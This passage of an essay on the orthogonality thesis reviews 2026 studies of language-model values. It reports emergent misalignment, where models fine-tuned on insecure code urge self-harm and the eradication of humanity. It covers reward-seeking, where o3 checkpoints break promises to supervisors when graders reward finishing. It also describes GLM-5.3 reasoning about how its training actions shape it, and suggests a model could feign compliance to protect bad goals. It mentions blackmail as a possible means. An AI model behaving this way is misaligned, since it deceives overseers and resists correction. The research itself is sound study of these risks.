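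Heylighen concedes some of this. He accepts that models need guardrails (further training to refuse harmful requests) and that users can sometimes get round them. He also accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for evidence to blackmail the user's boss. That would be an unethical means to a harmless end, which he rules out in the paperclip factory. Perhaps the difference is that people write about blackmail far more often than about making paperclips out of flesh. If so, our safety in the factory case depends on the idea being unfamiliar, and a more inventive model might think of it.

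He is probably right that a model trained on human text will usually behave in conventionally acceptable ways, and he cites evidence that models' moral reasoning improves as their general reasoning does. This correlation between ability and values is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

### When different kinds of value get mixed up

Learning everything together can also make a model confuse one kind of value with another. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each, with more grammatical errors in each successive version. In a second set, they kept the grammar unchanged and added a cheap or expensive object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist.

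People rated the morality of sentences almost independently of their grammar. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, the correlation was 0.46, and for the much larger Qwen2.5 72B it was 0.39. On a scale from −10 to 10, the small model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave a grammar rating of 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

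Morality distorted the models' judgements of economic value too. The objects' real prices were almost unrelated to the morality of the actions, yet the models' moral and economic ratings correlated at 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano.

For some of the models, Cho and colleagues then averaged the internal activity over 48 sentences about good actions, did the same for 48 sentences about bad ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's activity that tracks how moral something is. When they reversed the activity along this direction in Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. So the model's moral evaluation had been interfering with its judgement of prices.

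This counts against Heylighen's view that intelligence benefits from having human values mixed in with everything else, at least in this case. Confusing different kinds of value also doesn't look like an unavoidable effect of intelligence. A model's size had almost no relation to how much it confused them, and several models, including GPT-5.4 nano, rated grammar almost independently of morality.

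A model can rate a sentence as ungrammatical without having any goal. But if a model represents several kinds of value in nearly the same way, training that changes one may change the others. Cho and colleagues suspect this is why training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others, though they haven't tested the idea yet.

### Similar ability, different conduct

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on only examples of insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.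 They have since produced it in many other models by training them on bad advice, by rewarding them for cheating, and even by training them on examples that look harmless individually.

Emergent misalignment would tell us little about orthogonality if the extra training had simply damaged the models. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured conduct and ability separately. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, and tested them with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous weapons. They left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning, because a model that has learned to give bad medical advice will obviously give more of it. For each behaviour, they calculated

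shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceived people in 20 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 60 per cent afterwards, the shift would be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, or half of the way from its original score to the worst possible one. The measures of ability were science questions, mathematics problems and tests of following instructions. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for six of the models.

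| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Gemma-3-12B did slightly better on the ability tests after fine-tuning, even though its conduct had moved more than a fifth of the way to the worst possible. For six of the eight models, ability changed by no more than 1.7 points. The researchers also fine-tuned copies on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones, for the 12 datasets where this was possible, and the conduct of these copies hardly changed. So the bad answers caused the worse conduct, and a model could behave much worse while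 keeping nearly all of its measured ability.

However, most of the models gave fewer coherent answers after the extra training, and the scores for bad behaviour count only the coherent ones. Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset. Bad conduct across many topics doesn't necessarily mean that a model has a new final goal, since it may have learned to play a villain. The results are good evidence that similar ability can go with very different conduct, but weaker evidence that it can go with very different goals.

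The two most recent models barely changed, but this may not show that more advanced models resist bad values. Model size had no clear effect, and Domingues and colleagues suggest a technical explanation for Qwen3.8-27B. Their fine-tuning method adjusted attention, an important component, in only 16 of that model's 64 layers. A different method might have changed its conduct as much as any other model's.

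### Values that move together

Emergent misalignment suggests a limit on how easily training can change one value at a time. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a version that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. So the starting model seems to influence which sets of values a given kind of training can easily produce.

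The values don't always move together in the same way. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with eight general questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, and in 68 per cent of them, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. For example, one model might have become much more deceptive and the other more discriminatory.

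The effects of training on good behaviour can also spread. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, and found improvements on several broader tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight model, but got much weaker results with other models. If these effects prove reliable, a designer could make a model's values better or worse, though perhaps not one value at a time.

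Language models currently have rather similar values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered an international survey. The more advanced models clustered tightly in a region outside the range of the human groups. The researchers attribute this to developers' efforts to make models into stable, controllable tools. They also report that they could steer the models' values towards chosen targets without reducing the models' general abilities. That suggests the similarity comes from developers' choices rather than from a limit on which values can go with those abilities.

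Training on the same prompts can give a model different personas. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) ran 60 versions of an experiment in which a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, chose its own rewards for answering questions, mostly about itself. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. The resulting characters included a Party loyalist and a lover of the universe. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the resulting models weren't equally able, since one produced hyphenated word salad. But the runs show that prompts alone may do little to determine what a model says it cares about.

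### Does more training make models seek reward?

A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave the same way as one whose goal is a high score whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They used copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

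The researchers trained two versions of each copy of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave both versions a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

The early copy broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late copy, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers found a similar, though less uniform, trend in 14 other coding tests, where the invented preferences were about trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. When the conflict in the documents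 was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed much less during training.

The models presumably became more capable over the same period, so ability and an unwelcome goal seem to have grown together here. But the same study suggests that the kind of training matters. A version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a small course project, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably lead to reward-seeking.

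It is also unclear whether reward is a final goal for any of these models. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek a good score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Their test can't distinguish the two. If reward is only a means, models that behave similarly could have very different final goals.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

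In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues begin to describe mathematically why some traits spread during training. Their framework measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL*, a post about an earlier toy model, presents a hypothesis about one possible pressure, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

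For example, if a model has 1,000 training sessions spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in at most 100 sessions. A general strategy that works on every kind, such as working out what the grader wants and doing it, can earn reward in all 1,000. If there are 1,000 kinds of task instead, the trick can earn reward in only one session, while the general strategy can still earn it in all 1,000.

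Reward-seeking may still lose if the model rarely tries it at the start. In the toy model, however, enough variety can make it dominate even when its starting probability is very low. The boundary between these outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires variety to grow by a roughly constant factor.

But "work out what the user wants and do it" is also a general strategy, so variety should favour that too. The advantage of reward-seeking over helping depends on how often graders make mistakes. If graders reward the wrong thing in 10 of 1,000 sessions, a reward-seeker that understands them will do better in those 10 and no worse in the rest. That may be enough to make the model a reward-seeker if it starts out equally inclined to both strategies, but not if it starts out far more inclined to help. On this account, designers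 could make reward-seeking less likely by improving their graders, without making the model less intelligent.

So training may push capable models towards the goal of scoring well. This is closer to a real convergence of goals than anything in the earlier sections, but it is hardly reassuring, because a model that helps people only to score well has no reason to continue when nobody is grading it.

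### Models that think about their own training

Section 3 described agents that protect their goals when they modify themselves. Today's language models can't usually rewrite themselves, but their answers during training affect how training changes them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3 sometimes considered this effect in ordinary tests that didn't mention training. It reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might make the misbehaviour more common later. It also considered what kind of agent to become, and used this to decide what to do.

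This is a rough form of goal-content integrity that the model showed without being asked. In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. But a model with bad goals could reason the same way. If it always gave the answers its trainers wanted, training would have nothing to correct, and the model could pursue its own goals later. On Puria's account, each reward might even strengthen the desire to protect the bad goals, because that desire would be the motive behind the rewarded answers.

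Højmark and Newman guess that this habit grew out of reasoning about graders and rewards during the model's training. That is plausible, because a model that often reasons about what will earn a reward could easily start reasoning about how that reward will change it.

Protecting a goal this way could also defeat it. Suppose the grader in one training task expects an answer that an honest model believes is wrong. The model might reason that an honest answer would earn a low score, and that training would then make it less honest. It could give the expected answer to prevent this, but that would be dishonest, and an agent that kept doing it would be training itself to be dishonest.

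### Which limits apply now?

The table below covers each limit. A limit "binds" if it prevents a system from having or keeping a goal that somebody has reason to care about, or makes that much less likely. Most of the limits that might bind later depend on a system being able to rewrite itself or having rivals that its developers don't control.

| Limit | Does it bind? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has too little memory for the goal | Does not bind | A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A goal a million words long takes about 6 megabytes. |
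| The agent lacks the concepts that the goal involves | Binds simple present systems | A thermostat can't want fair elections. Large language models have concepts for most things that people can describe. |
| A goal must affect the agent's decisions | Binds present systems | A chatbot that recites an instruction and then ignores it doesn't have that goal. More reliable models should have less trouble with this. |
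| Part of the goal takes more resources to keep than it is worth | Might bind self-modifying systems | Present models don't choose which parts of themselves to delete. |
| The goal is contradictory | Does not bind | It rules out only goals that nobody could achieve. |
| The agent urgently wants to be stupid | Might bind self-modifying systems | A present model with this desire would have little power to act on it. |
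| The agent makes small mistakes when it modifies itself | Might bind self-modifying systems | The mistakes could add up over many changes. At present, developers make the changes and can test the results. |
| Other agents reward or punish it for its goal | Might bind competing systems | Nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably, and developers can change them without having to bargain. |
| Its preferences are inconsistent | Might bind competing systems | Present models are useful despite many inconsistencies, but a clever rival might exploit them. |
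| A new understanding of the world unsettles the goal | Might bind self-modifying systems | A system that kept learning might have to reinterpret its goal. Most present models stop changing once training ends. |
| Moral knowledge rules out immoral goals | Does not bind present systems | Models can judge morality much as people do, and a little extra training can still make models behave badly. This doesn't settle what a superintelligence would do. |
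| The goal makes the agent slower or weaker than its rivals | Might bind competing systems | At present, developers and customers decide which models survive, so a small disadvantage needn't be fatal. |
| The usual training seldom produces the goal | Binds present systems | Human text and imperfect graders make some goals much likelier than others, but different training can produce different goals. |
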